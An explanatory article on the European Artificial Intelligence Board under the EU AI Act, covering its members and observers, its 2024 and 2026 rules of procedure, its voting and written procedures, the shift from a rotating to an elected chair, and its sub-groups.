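# The European Artificial Intelligence Board: members, chair, rules of procedure and sub-groups

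## What the Board is and who sits on it

The European Artificial Intelligence Board is a European Union body that advises the governments of the 27 member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, on applying the AI Act. Each member state has one representative on the Board. The Board held its first official meeting in September 2024 and its tenth in November 2026.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency about AI-generated content, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states, but national authorities do most of the enforcement and could interpret it differently.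 The Board's main purpose is to keep their interpretations consistent.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that helps carry out the Act. It oversees general-purpose models and also serves as the Board's secretariat. In each member state, a market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market and enforces the rules on them, and it can inspect source code where necessary. A notifying authority assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies, which are the organisations authorised to check whether certain high-risk systems meet the law's requirements before they go on sale. Every member state needs at least one authority of each kind, according to Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*. A government can create a new agency for the work or give it to an existing one.

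Article 66 of the Act lists the Board's tasks. The Board helps coordinate the national authorities and shares expertise and good practice among them. It helps align their administrative practices, for instance on when an authority may let a system skip the normal conformity assessment. It advises the Commission on guidelines and on draft delegated and implementing acts, the secondary legislation the Commission uses to fill in the Act's details. Its remit also covers broader AI policy, including the uptake of AI in Europe and the EU's part in international initiatives. According to the European Commission's page on the Board, the Commission and the Board confirmed in August 2025 that a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models was an adequate way to show compliance, and in July 2026 they did the same for a code on labelling AI-generated content.

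The Board cannot force a national authority to do anything. Novelli and colleagues contrast it with the European Data Protection Board, which can issue binding decisions in disputes between national data protection authorities. That power became important because of contentious rulings by the Irish authority on the big technology companies with headquarters in Ireland. If a member state reads the AI Act idiosyncratically, the AI Board can advise against that reading but cannot overrule it. Novelli and colleagues worry most about how countries where democracy is weakening might read the limits on remote biometric identification in public places.

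### The representatives

Article 65 creates the Board and fixes its membership. The European Commission's *Article 65* page carries the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026. Each member state designates one representative for three years and may renew the designation once, which caps a person's service at six years. The state must also make sure that its representative meets three conditions:

- The representative has the competences and powers at home that active work on the Board's tasks requires.
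- The representative is the state's single contact point for the Board and, where appropriate, for stakeholders as well.
- The representative has the power to bring consistency and coordination to the work of the national authorities under the Act, which includes collecting data and information from them.

All three conditions concern a person's standing within a national administration. None requires technical knowledge of AI, and a skilled engineer without authority over anyone would not qualify. The third condition is probably hardest to meet in countries that divide market surveillance among many sectoral regulators, because one person has to get answers from all of them.

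The Act leaves open which institution the representative comes from, so a government can send a regulator or a civil servant from a ministry. Recital 149, part of the explanatory preamble, allows "any persons belonging to public entities" who have the necessary competences and powers, to give member states flexibility (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 149 Establishment of Regulation Board*). Article 57 of the Commission's original proposal of April 2021, COM(2021) 206, reserved the national seats for the supervisory authorities, each represented by its head or an equivalent senior official.

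Ireland has done the latter. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, a news item from November 2026, names Jean Carberry as chair of the Board. Only a member state's representative may chair it, so Carberry must hold the Irish seat. RegHorizon's *Dialogue as infrastructure* identifies Carberry as Assistant Secretary in Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026), a law signed on 21 July 2026 establishes a separate regulator, the AI Office of Ireland, as an independent statutory body to coordinate the Act's implementation across the country.

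That body will also be Ireland's "single point of contact" for the Act, which is easily confused with the contact point in the second condition above. The single point of contact is an authority that each state names under Article 70, while the contact point for the Board is the state's representative. Ireland's representative is an official from the ministry rather than the authority, and so has to coordinate an agency that the law makes independent. The 2021 draft would have avoided this problem by giving the seat to the head of the regulator.

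The rules of procedure that the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) adopted at its first meeting (the 2024 rules) add a few things that are not in the Act. The members are "high-level" representatives in these rules, but Article 65 does not use that adjective. Each state may also appoint one alternate, who can attend in the representative's place and cast the state's vote. The rules do not specify whether the three conditions or the six-year cap apply to alternates. Members can also bring national experts, who neither represent the member nor vote.

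These provisions governed the first ten meetings. On 18 November 2026 the Board endorsed new rules (the 2026 rules), which apply from the meeting that the Commission expects in early March 2027. The European Commission's announcement, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), describes only one of the changes, an elected chair with a two-year term, so it does not show whether the provisions on alternates, or those on observers below, have changed.

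The Board began work well before the law required it to exist. The Commission hosted a preparatory session on 19 June 2024, before the Act entered into force, and the first official meeting followed on 10 September, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024). Under Article 113, the chapter on governance, which includes Article 65, applied only from 2 August 2025, and by then the Board had met four times. Article 65 sets no start date for the three-year terms of members whose governments designated them in 2024. Those terms end in September 2027 if counted from the first meeting, or in August 2028 if counted from the day the article applied.

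The membership rules, set out in Article 65, have not changed since. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, altered other parts of the law. The Commission marks new and amended passages in its consolidated text, and none are in Article 65.

The minutes of the third meeting, on 24 March 2025, in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025) list 26 of the 27 member states as attending, all but Romania. They also list Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the Commission and an unexplained "EU". The list does not distinguish participants who could vote from those who could not.

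### Others in the room

Under Article 65(2), only the representatives of the member states are members of the Board. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, attends the meetings and runs the secretariat, but takes no part in votes. The Commission's press release on the first meeting wrongly described the Board as "comprised of high-level representatives from the Commission and all EU Member States", and Agence Europe's news report *AI Board holds first orientation meeting* repeated the description. The Commission's current page on the Board correctly says that it consists of representatives from each member state, with the AI Office in support.

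The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, is an observer, so it may speak but has no vote. The 2021 draft would have made it a full member alongside the national supervisory authorities. The demotion is a little odd, because under the Act the EDPS is the market surveillance authority when an EU institution or agency uses an AI system, as the current Supervisor, Wiewiórowski (2026), reminded members of the European Parliament in *IMCO-LIBE AI Act Working Group*. It therefore has the same role for the EU's administration that national regulators have in their own countries, and the Board has treated it as a working partner. In September 2026 the members discussed a scheme to second staff from national market surveillance authorities to the EDPS, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026).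 Still, observer status makes sense on a Board that gives each member state's government one seat and one vote, since the EDPS answers to none of those governments.

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are also observers. They are not in the EU but belong to the European Economic Area, which extends much of the EU's single market to them. Article 65 does not mention them, but Article 9 of the 2024 rules makes them observers and also admits them and the EDPS to the sub-groups. Observers can contribute to meetings. For example, Norway gave a presentation on AI literacy alongside Austria in December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024).

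The Board can invite other national or EU authorities, bodies or individual experts to attend when an item concerns them. The chair may let them offer expertise, but the 2024 rules bar them, unlike observers, from helping to formulate the Board's positions. Outside speakers at the tenth meeting included someone who co-wrote a proposed strategy for Europe on transformative AI, and Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's Special Envoy for Industrial AI.

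### How outsiders become observers

Under Article 9 of the 2024 rules, the AI Office can grant observer status only if the Commission's services and the Board agree. Candidates for EU membership and other non-EU countries can become observers if their involvement is in the interest of the Union. Individuals, organisations and public entities can also become observers, for single meetings or for a fixed period, either by direct invitation or after a call for applications.

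Two candidate countries have joined this way. Ukraine asked to join in March 2025 and first attended on 24 October that year, when its delegation reported on its plans to adopt rules modelled on the AI Act. *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, describes the country as an observer, although the headline suggests a fuller status. The Cypriot presidency of the Council of the EU (member states chair the Council in six-month turns) announced Moldova's admission at the Board's eighth meeting, in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. Moldova first took part on 17 September.

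At its meeting of 24 March 2025, the Board considered a request for observer status from the secretariats of two European Parliament committees, IMCO (internal market and consumer protection) and LIBE (civil liberties, justice and home affairs). Members decided "to further analyse the request". At the same meeting they did agree, by consensus, to let the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators observe the sub-group on regulatory sandboxes, the schemes in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision.

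The Commission's later announcements don't mention a decision on the Parliament's request. Its page on the Board lists only the EDPS and the three EEA countries as observers, but the page also omits Ukraine and Moldova, so the Parliament's absence from it proves little. Members of the Parliament do follow the Act through a working group of the same two committees, which the AI Office's director has briefed, according to the Parliament's page on the group's work. The secretariats presumably wanted members to hear the member states debate each other, and a briefing is a poor substitute for that.

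### The Board and the other advisory bodies

The Act sets up two further advisory bodies. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts and focuses on general-purpose models. The Advisory Forum includes companies, civil society and academia. Novelli and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the EU needed "three separate entities with pretty similar compositions". They accepted that the Board was needed to give the member states representation and some independence from the EU institutions, but proposed merging the Panel and the Forum.

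The claim about composition was made before the Panel or the Forum had any members, and the appointments of June 2026 do not support it. The Board consists of 27 state officials. The Panel has 60 experts. None of them may work for or have a contract with a provider of AI models, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, published when the Commission set the Panel's rules. The Forum has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, by the count in Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). One of the Forum's two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents the non-commercial members, and the other, Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese company Starkdata, represents the commercial ones.

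The worry about overlapping work has proved better founded. In November 2026 the AI Office asked the Forum to discuss AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for its advice. Many of these products run on general-purpose models, which are the Panel's subject. Merging the two bodies would be an awkward solution, however, because it would put employees of AI companies in the same body as experts who must be independent of those companies to be appointed.

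The Board is also more involved in these bodies than a strict separation would suggest. Novelli and colleagues write that the Commission alone appoints the Panel, but elsewhere in the article they mention consultation with the Board. According to Agence Europe, each member state nominates a candidate, and the Commission and the Board then jointly select the members. For now, the three bodies are dealing with the overlap by talking to one another. Carberry and the Panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, addressed the Forum on 16 November 2026, and two days later Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lázaro Cabrera spoke to the Board.

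## How the Board meets and decides

Under the 2024 rules, the Board can adopt a document at a meeting or by a written vote. The 2026 rules may change any of the deadlines and majorities for either method, except those the Act sets.

### Calling a meeting

Under Article 65(8) of the Act, the AI Office convenes the Board "upon request of the Chair". Article 2 of the Board's 2024 rules repeats this phrase, but under Article 3 the AI Office convenes meetings "in consultation with the Chair" and must call one if the chair or a simple majority of the members (14 of the 27) asks for it. The AI Office can therefore call a meeting that the chair never requested, and 14 governments can require one that the chair does not want. Letting 14 governments summon their own Board is easy to defend, but giving the initiative to the AI Office is harder to reconcile with the Act. This matters little as long as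 the AI Office and the chair agree on dates.

The AI Office must announce a physical meeting 30 calendar days ahead and should "in principle" announce a virtual one ten days ahead. The rules also allow hybrid meetings but set no separate notice period for them. Physical meetings normally take place on the Commission's premises. The Commission pays for travel only in exceptional cases, and for at most one person per state.

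The rules require two meetings a year, at least one of them in person. The Board has met about twice as often. The European Commission's page on the Board lists two meetings in the last four months of 2024, four in 2025 and four in 2026. The longest gap between meetings was 116 days, over the summer of 2025, and the shortest was the next one, 41 days from 24 October to 4 December. The AI Office also holds virtual technical briefings between meetings, which are not counted here. It scheduled two for April 2025, one on the draft code of practice for general-purpose models and one on the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system.

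### Agenda, papers and delegations

The AI Office drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair and sends it out with the meeting notice. The draft should show which documents the Board will vote on. Any member can suggest an item, and the AI Office and the chair must consider it. If at least three states make a reasoned request, the AI Office "should" add their item to the draft. The rules use "shall" for most duties, so this wording gives the three states a strong claim, but perhaps not a right, to have their item included.

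In practice, a proposal from one state can be enough to prompt the Board to act. The European Commission's minutes of the March 2025 meeting record that a single representative proposed a sub-group to review the rules of procedure, and that the Board agreed to create it. The Board also adopts the agenda at the start of each meeting and can change it then, so the AI Office doesn't have final control over it.

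Members must receive the papers at least seven calendar days before the meeting. In urgent cases the AI Office can cut this to three days with the chair's prior approval. A week is short for an official who has to consult several national ministries and regulators. In March 2025, several members asked for longer consultation periods on the guidelines and other documents that the Commission was preparing under the Act.

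Representatives who want to bring national experts must send the experts' names and functions to the AI Office five days before the meeting. The AI Office may limit each delegation to two people at a physical meeting and four at a virtual or hybrid one. The delegation must include the representative or the alternate. The AI Office can admit more experts if a member gives reasons in writing.

The Board spends much of its meetings on presentations and discussion. The second meeting, in December 2024, lasted a full day. According to the European Commission, members heard presentations on national approaches to governance, work with Singapore and progress on the code for general-purpose models, and discussed the upcoming guidelines on prohibited practices. They also adopted the terms of reference of several sub-groups.

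### Consensus and formal votes

The Board can issue opinions, recommendations and advice at the Commission's request or on its own initiative. It aims to adopt them by consensus. Members may first make statements on a draft, and the final text must take these into account. If no member objects, the chair can declare the document adopted without a vote, provided the item was on the agenda. If any member asks for a formal vote, the chair must call one.

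The March 2025 minutes record five decisions by consensus and no formal votes. The members adopted the agenda, a plan for joint communication about the Act and a batch of terms of reference. They also created the review sub-group and admitted an observer to another sub-group. At its meeting of 20 March 2026, the Board endorsed three reports from its sub-groups, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026).

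In a formal vote each state has one vote, and a text needs "a simple majority of the members of the Board", which is 14 of the 27 however many attend. An abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If 20 states attend and vote 13 to 7 in favour, the text fails. The chair's state keeps its vote, but the chair has no casting vote to break a tie. A casting vote would rarely matter, because a tie is possible only if at least one state abstains or is absent.

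The rules set no quorum, or minimum attendance. The threshold of 14 has the same effect for formal votes, but there is no minimum for decisions by consensus. Under the rules, the chair could declare a text adopted if only ten states attended and none objected. This drafting gap is unlikely to matter in practice if attendance stays near the 26 states that came in March 2025.

### Votes in writing

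The chair and the AI Office can propose a written vote, and members can suggest one to them. They may first invite comments on the draft for at least 14 days. The AI Office then sends out the text and sets a deadline at least five working days away. It has three calendar days after the deadline to tell the members the result. Sub-groups can use the same procedure.

The chair cannot declare a consensus in a written vote. The threshold is still a simple majority of the members, but a state that does not reply in time counts as agreeing. If six states support a text, nine oppose it and 12 take no position, the text fails at a meeting because it needs 14 votes. In a written vote, it passes by 18 to 9 if those 12 states do not reply. A text could pass in writing without any state voting for it if at least 14 states did not reply. The rules don't cover a state that replies in order to abstain.

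A practical argument for the silence rule is that officials with no strong view on a text may not reply, and if their silence counted as opposition, the Board could struggle to adopt anything between meetings. But a majority in a written vote may not reflect much actual support, especially when members have had only a week to respond.

A simple majority of the members can stop a written vote and make the AI Office call a meeting as soon as possible. This adds little protection for opponents of a text, because the same 14 states could vote it down in writing. The nine opponents in the example would need five more states either to stop the vote or to win it. The provision is more useful to states that want to amend a text, since the rules provide for comments before a written vote but not during it. An opponent has a much stronger position at a meeting, where one state can insist on a formal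 vote and the supporters then need 14 votes.

### The assessments of the codes of practice

The Board's most prominent decisions so far are its assessments of two voluntary codes of practice, and it probably adopted both in writing.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI models came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the Board endorsed it on 1 August, one day before the Act's obligations for new models took effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice* reports that the Commission found that the code met Article 56(6) of the Act and noted that the Board would issue its own assessment.

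The code on marking and labelling AI-generated content came out on 10 June 2026. The Commission judged it adequate on 8 July and the Board did so on 9 July, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*.

The Commission lists no Board meeting on 1 August 2025 or 9 July 2026, the dates of the two assessments. The last meeting before the 2025 assessment was on 30 June, when the final code was not yet out. The last one before the 2026 assessment was on 11 June, the day after publication and four weeks before the assessment. The Commission does not state on its page how the members adopted either document, but the 2024 rules provide only the written procedure for adopting a document outside a meeting.

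The timing is consistent with the Board having used the written procedure. In 2025 the Board had 22 days between the publication of the code and its assessment, just enough for a 14-day comment period and a vote of five working days. In 2026 a written vote ending on 9 July would have had to start by 2 July, so members would have been voting before the Commission issued its opinion. If the Board used the written procedure, the majorities behind the codes could include states that never replied.

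Counting silence as approval is less worrying because the members had already seen drafts of the codes. In March 2025 they discussed the third draft of the code for general-purpose models and welcomed the recent changes to it. A year later the people leading the work on the labelling code presented its second draft to the Board, and that draft already included contributions that member states had submitted through the Board. The governments had therefore helped write a text they later assessed. This makes it less likely that silent members didn't know what they were approving, but it also made a negative assessment unlikely.

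Both law firms call the outcomes "adequacy decisions", a stronger term than the "adequacy assessment" in the titles of the Board's own documents. The assessments still have practical consequences. For companies that sign the labelling code, enforcement will focus on whether they keep to it, and authorities may count this in their favour when setting fines, according to Reed Smith. Companies that do not sign have to show compliance in other ways and may face more requests for information. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, and market surveillance authorities can still investigate signatories. The Board's approval presumably makes these national authorities less likely to treat the code as inadequate, since the member states' governments have collectively accepted it.

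### Minutes and publication

After a meeting, the AI Office has ten days to send out a list of action points. It also drafts the minutes, for which the chair is responsible, and must send them to the members within 30 days and at least 14 days before the next meeting. The Board met on 24 October 2025 and again on 4 December, so under the 14-day limit the October minutes were due by 20 November, three days before the 30-day limit. The minutes of the March 2025 meeting are dated 23 April, 30 days after the meeting.

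Members have seven days to ask for corrections to the minutes. As written, the rules treat the minutes as accepted if members "have sent any objection or revision request" in that time, but the drafters presumably left out a "not".

The rules require minutes to be "meaningful and complete", but those of the March 2025 meeting seldom show which government held which view. They attribute most opinions to "AI Board members" or "several AI Board members". At that meeting, one member brought up how detailed the minutes should be, and the Board agreed that members who want their position recorded must say so while speaking. This lets officials speak more freely, but makes it hard for a national parliament or a journalist to find out what their government argued for.

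The AI Office must publish the agendas, the list of participants and the minutes, which are available in the Commission's register of expert groups. It can remove confidential parts after consulting the chair. The published minutes of March 2025 skip items 5 and 8 without explanation, though these may have been lunch and a coffee break. The attendance list gives the states and organisations present, and can name individuals only with their consent. People can request other documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on public access to documents.

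### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

Members, observers, invited experts and their staff must keep information they obtain through the Board's work confidential, as Article 78 of the Act requires. Before the Board adopts the agenda, members can ask the chair to exclude observers from particular items or a whole meeting, and the chair decides. Excluded observers receive minutes without the items they missed.

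This provision has no exception for the EDPS, even though under Article 65(2) of the Act the EDPS "shall participate as observer". Asking the EDPS to leave for one sensitive item is probably defensible, but excluding it from an entire meeting would be hard to reconcile with the Act. The AI Office is not an observer, so members cannot use this provision to exclude the Commission from a discussion.

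Before taking part, outside experts, observers and other guests must declare to the chair and the AI Office any interest that could compromise their independence, unless they represent a public authority. For example, Lázaro Cabrera, who works for a civil society organisation, would have had to do so before speaking to the Board in November 2026. The 27 representatives are exempt because they all represent public authorities. The exemption makes sense because they are there to speak for their governments, but it leaves any private interests of their own to national rules.

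When someone declares an interest, the AI Office passes the declaration to the Board, which considers the nature and size of the interest and how far it is likely to influence the person's position. The Board can ask the person for more information before it decides whether there is a conflict. If there is one, the AI Office takes appropriate measures in consultation with the chair and keeps a record of the case.

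### Changing the rules

The Board needs a two-thirds majority to adopt or amend its rules of procedure, under Article 65(5) of the Act and Article 19 of the 2024 rules. Neither provision specifies whether this means two thirds of all members or only of those who vote. If it means all 27 members, a change needs 18 votes, so ten states could block it. The 2024 rules do specify this for ordinary decisions, which need a majority "of the members of the Board".

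The difference is small at a well-attended meeting. If 26 states vote, two thirds is still 18. If only 18 vote, however, 12 votes would be enough to change the rules, though an ordinary opinion would still need 14. Counting all the members is therefore the more sensible reading, but the text is ambiguous.

The 2024 rules require a review whenever a simple majority of the members ask for one, and also two years after adoption, which was September 2026. The Board started early by creating its review sub-group in March 2025, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that the states were still divided in November 2025 over how to change the rules. The European Commission's announcement of the 2026 rules gives no vote count. The new rules cannot give the AI Office a vote or lower the two-thirds threshold, because both points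 are in the Act. The Act does not include the rule that silence counts as agreement, so the Board was free to drop it.

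## How the chair is chosen

The AI Act's only requirement for the Board's chair is that the post go to one of the member states' representatives (Article 65(8)), which excludes the Commission and outside experts. Article 65(5) leaves the selection process, the length of the term and the chair's tasks to the Board's rules of procedure. For the Advisory Forum, by contrast, the Act itself sets the term of the two co-chairs at two years, renewable once.

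Under Article 57 of its 2021 proposal, the Commission would have chaired the Board, convened its meetings and prepared the agenda, and the Board would have needed the Commission's consent to adopt rules of procedure. Under the final Act, the member states hold the chair and write the rules without the Commission's consent, but the AI Office still convenes the meetings and prepares the agenda.

### The rotation

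Under the European Artificial Intelligence Board's 2024 rules, the chair rotated every six months, starting with Hungary, followed by Poland and then Denmark. These countries held the Council presidency in the same order, although the rules do not mention the presidency.

Kroet, in *Commission brings medical, toys rules in line with AI Act*, reported from a meeting document that the chair would follow the Council presidency only until the end of 2025, while the Board looked for a way to make the post more stable. The rules gave the Board until 1 January 2026 to decide how to select the chair and how long the term should be, and to amend the rules accordingly. They included no fallback if the Board missed the deadline.

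Hungary's turn began at the meeting after the one at which the Board adopted its rules, so it chaired only one meeting, in December 2024. The European Commission's *Second meeting AI Board* also links that meeting to the Hungarian presidency. Poland chaired the next two, the second on the last day of its turn. Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland then chaired two each.

### The campaign for an elected chair

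A week before the Board's first official meeting, *EU countries make significant changes to AI Board’s procedures, structure* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported, based on internal documents, that national representatives had significantly amended the draft rules to limit the Commission's influence. The final version cites the Commission's standard rules for expert groups, so the national representatives were probably reworking a Commission template.

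Member states could use the review sub-group that the Board created in March 2025 to reopen the subject of how the chair is chosen. According to the European Commission's minutes, several members supported creating the sub-group, and the Commission was to ask the states for nominations. Under the 2024 rules, the Commission's AI Office chairs the sub-groups, so Commission officials may have led a review of their own role.

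On 29 September, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI regulators’ body set to change leadership structure to elected head* that an elected head would replace the rotation from early 2026. Two weeks later, Austria proposed a much broader reform. According to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge*, the proposal would have strengthened an elected chair and clarified the AI Office's role. It also covered the procedures for meetings and decisions and the Board's relations with its working groups. It could have reduced the Commission's influence significantly, but it was unclear how many states supported it. The states were due to discuss it on 24 October.

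The states then seem to have decided to reform the rules in stages. According to *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* (Bertuzzi, 2025), in early November they still had to settle the length of the chair's term and how often the Board could renew it, but an election in December looked possible. Bertuzzi reported on 25 November that the states had failed to agree on how to approach the changes in time for the 4 December meeting. The Board was instead due to decide at that meeting whether to extend the rotation until June 2026, with Cyprus in the chair.

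These reports do not identify the states on each side, so it is hard to tell whether states objected to an elected chair or to the rest of the Austrian plan. A small group of states could have blocked either, because any change to the rules needs a two-thirds majority.

The Board evidently extended the rotation, since Cyprus chaired the meeting of 20 March 2026. The extension discussed in November 2025 ran only until June, so Ireland's turn in the second half of the year would have required another decision. The European Commission's report on the March meeting does not mention one. The Board may have made that decision in June or in writing, or its December 2025 decision may have extended the rotation for longer than Bertuzzi expected.

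On 17 September 2026 the members discussed the Board's organisation and governance, according to The Watcher Post. They endorsed the 2026 rules at the next meeting, on 18 November, ten and a half months after the deadline they had set themselves. The new rules include the elected chair that Austria wanted, but the European Commission's announcement does not indicate what happened to the rest of Austria's proposal.

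### The two-year chair

Under the 2026 rules, the Board will elect its chair for two years. Neither the Commission's announcement nor the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) explains how candidates are nominated, what majority they need or whether a chair can serve again. Neither mentions deputies, the removal of a chair or any change in the chair's tasks.

The Act allows only the 27 representatives to stand for chair, which excludes the observers and probably the alternates.

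The Act requires a two-thirds majority to adopt the rules of procedure, but not to choose a chair. If the Board applies its ordinary threshold, a candidate will need 14 votes to win, so an election with three or more candidates could take several rounds.

The 2024 rules do not provide for a deputy chair or specify whether an alternate can preside when the chair is away. A two-year term makes this gap more serious. The European Data Protection Board has deputy chairs for this purpose. One of them, Zdravko Vukić, chaired its plenary on 8 June 2026, according to *EDPB meets with EU Commissioner McGrath* (2026), a notice from AZOP, Croatia's data protection authority.

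It is also unclear whether the post will belong to a person or a country. Under the rotation, it belonged in practice to a country. The March 2025 minutes list the chair as "PL", for Poland. The Commission wrote that the Irish presidency chaired the November 2026 meeting, although Uuk names Jean Carberry as the chair. If Carberry had left the ministry in October, another Irish official would presumably have taken over. If an elected chair leaves, the Board could hold a new election or let that person's successor finish the term. A new election would fit Article 65(8) better, because the members would have chosen a particular representative.

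A representative's three-year mandate can end before a two-year term as chair does. If a government designated its representative in September 2024 and the Board elected that person chair in March 2027, the term as chair would run until March 2029, but the mandate as representative would end in September 2027, after six months in the chair. Even if the mandate ran to August 2028, the later of the two possible dates, it would end seven months too early. In either case, the chair would need the home government to renew the designation to serve the full two years.

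This is an inference from the Act, and the 2026 rules may deal with the problem, for example by requiring candidates to show that their governments intend to renew them. The rules cannot extend the mandate, because the Act fixes its length. If they allow re-election, a second term would run until March 2031, and a representative whose six years began in September 2024 would have to leave six months before it ended.

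The need for renewal gives one government a say over a chair whom the whole Board elected. In the months before that government decides, the chair might be reluctant to oppose its position on a guideline, for instance. Most governments, however, would probably be glad to renew an official who chairs an EU body.

### The gap before the election

Ireland's Council presidency ends on 31 December 2026, and the Commission expects the next Board meeting in early March 2027. The announcement doesn't specify who will chair the Board in between. Lithuania takes over the Council presidency on 1 January, so it would chair next if the Board extended the rotation again. Alternatively, Ireland could stay on until the election.

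The question matters before the meeting begins because the AI Office has to consult the chair on the draft agenda. Under the 2024 rules, the draft agenda for a physical meeting in early March is due by early February. The Commission says the March meeting will run under the new rules, but the preparations may still fall under the 2024 rules.

The Board could avoid most of the gap by electing the chair in writing in January. But the old procedure counts a state's silence as agreement, and with two candidates it isn't clear which one a silent state would be agreeing to. An election at the start of the March meeting would be simpler, but someone would have to preside over it. On a strict reading of Article 65(8), that person must be a representative, not an official of the AI Office.

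Neither the Commission's announcement of 20 November nor Uuk's newsletter of 24 November names a candidate. Carberry could stand if Ireland keeps the same representative, and former chairs who still represent their countries could also stand.

### Rotation or election

The best argument for an election is continuity. Under the rotation, no country chaired more than two meetings in a row. At the Board's usual pace of four meetings a year, an elected chair would chair about eight in a term. If the Board elects its first chair in March, the term will cover 2 December 2027, when, according to Uuk, some users of high-risk systems must start assessing the effects on fundamental rights. Under the rotation, the chair would change less than a month after that date.

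The rotation's main advantage is that each of the 27 states gets an equal turn, every thirteen and a half years, whatever its size or popularity. With two-year terms, giving every state one turn would take 54 years, so most of today's representatives will never chair the Board. An election lets the members choose someone who is good at the job, but it invites bargaining over a post that used to change hands automatically. Because each state has one vote, a few large countries cannot decide the result among themselves.

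Electing the chair also separates the Board from the Council presidency, which leads the member states' negotiations on new EU laws, including changes to the AI Act. At the meeting of 20 March 2026, Cyprus chaired the Board and updated it on the Digital Omnibus, for which the member states had agreed their negotiating position a week earlier. This was convenient because the members heard from the government running the talks, but that government was then both leading the states' work on amending the Act and chairing the body that advises on applying it. An elected chair would usually avoid this overlap, unless the chair's country took over the presidency during the two-year term.

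An election is less certain to strengthen the member states against the Commission. A chair who leaves after six months depends heavily on the AI Office, whose staff remain and know the files. A two-year term gives the chair time to learn them, and being elected gives a chair more authority than taking the post by rotation. But a government holding the Council presidency already has extra staff and political attention, while an elected chair from a small ministry may have neither and could rely on the AI Office even more.

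The chair's powers were modest under the 2024 rules. If the 2026 rules changed only how the chair is selected, the chair will have more time and authority but the same limited control over the Board's work.

### Two other EU boards

The AI Board falls between two other models in EU law. The European Data Protection Board consists of the heads of the national data protection authorities, or their representatives, and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The European Board for Digital Services brings together the national authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediary services.

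| Board | Chair | Chair's term | Who prepares the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board, 2021 proposal | The Commission | No fixed term | The Commission |
| AI Board, 2024 rules | A state's representative, by rotation | Six months | The AI Office, in consultation with the chair |
| AI Board, 2026 rules | An elected representative | Two years | The AI Office, under the Act |
| European Data Protection Board | An elected member | Five years, renewable once | The chair |
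| European Board for Digital Services | The Commission | No fixed term | The Commission |

The 2021 proposal would have had the Commission chair the AI Board, much as it chairs the European Board for Digital Services, without a vote, under Article 62 of the Digital Services Act. The 2026 rules bring the AI Board closer to the model of the European Data Protection Board, whose members elect a chair and two deputies by simple majority under Article 73 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

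Who enforces each law helps to explain the difference. The Commission is the main enforcer of the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, whereas national authorities enforce the GDPR. The AI Act divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities. Having a chair from a member state and a secretariat from the Commission fits that division reasonably well.

Whatever the length of the term, the AI Board's chair will remain weaker than the chair of the European Data Protection Board because the AI Board's chair has less control over the secretariat. The European Data Protection Supervisor provides the Data Protection Board's secretariat, but under Article 75 of the GDPR the secretariat works only on the chair's instructions. The AI Act contains no such rule for the AI Office, which provides the AI Board's secretariat and whose staff answer to the Commission.

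## The two standing sub-groups and the other sub-groups

Sub-groups do much of the Board's detailed work. Article 65(6) of the AI Act requires two standing (permanent) sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities. The Board can create others, standing or temporary, to examine particular issues.

The members of the two standing sub-groups come from the authorities that apply the Act day to day, so they may not work for the same institutions as the Board's representatives. In Ireland, for example, a ministry official sits on the Board, but the seat on the market surveillance sub-group should go to the new regulator, the AI Office of Ireland, once it becomes the country's single point of contact.

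### The sub-group for market surveillance authorities

Some countries have many market surveillance authorities, each responsible for a different sector. In *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups*, a letter of 28 July 2025, the European Commission's AI Office asked each member state for one technical-level representative and one substitute, both from the authority that acts as the single point of contact.

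Malta divides the work between two authorities. The Information and Data Protection Commissioner (IDPC) covers high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and border control, and democracy and justice, while the Malta Digital Innovation Authority covers the rest. Each sent an official to a meeting of the sub-group in Rome in mid-2026, according to the IDPC (2026). A country with ten sectoral regulators could not include them all if the AI Office limited it to two people.

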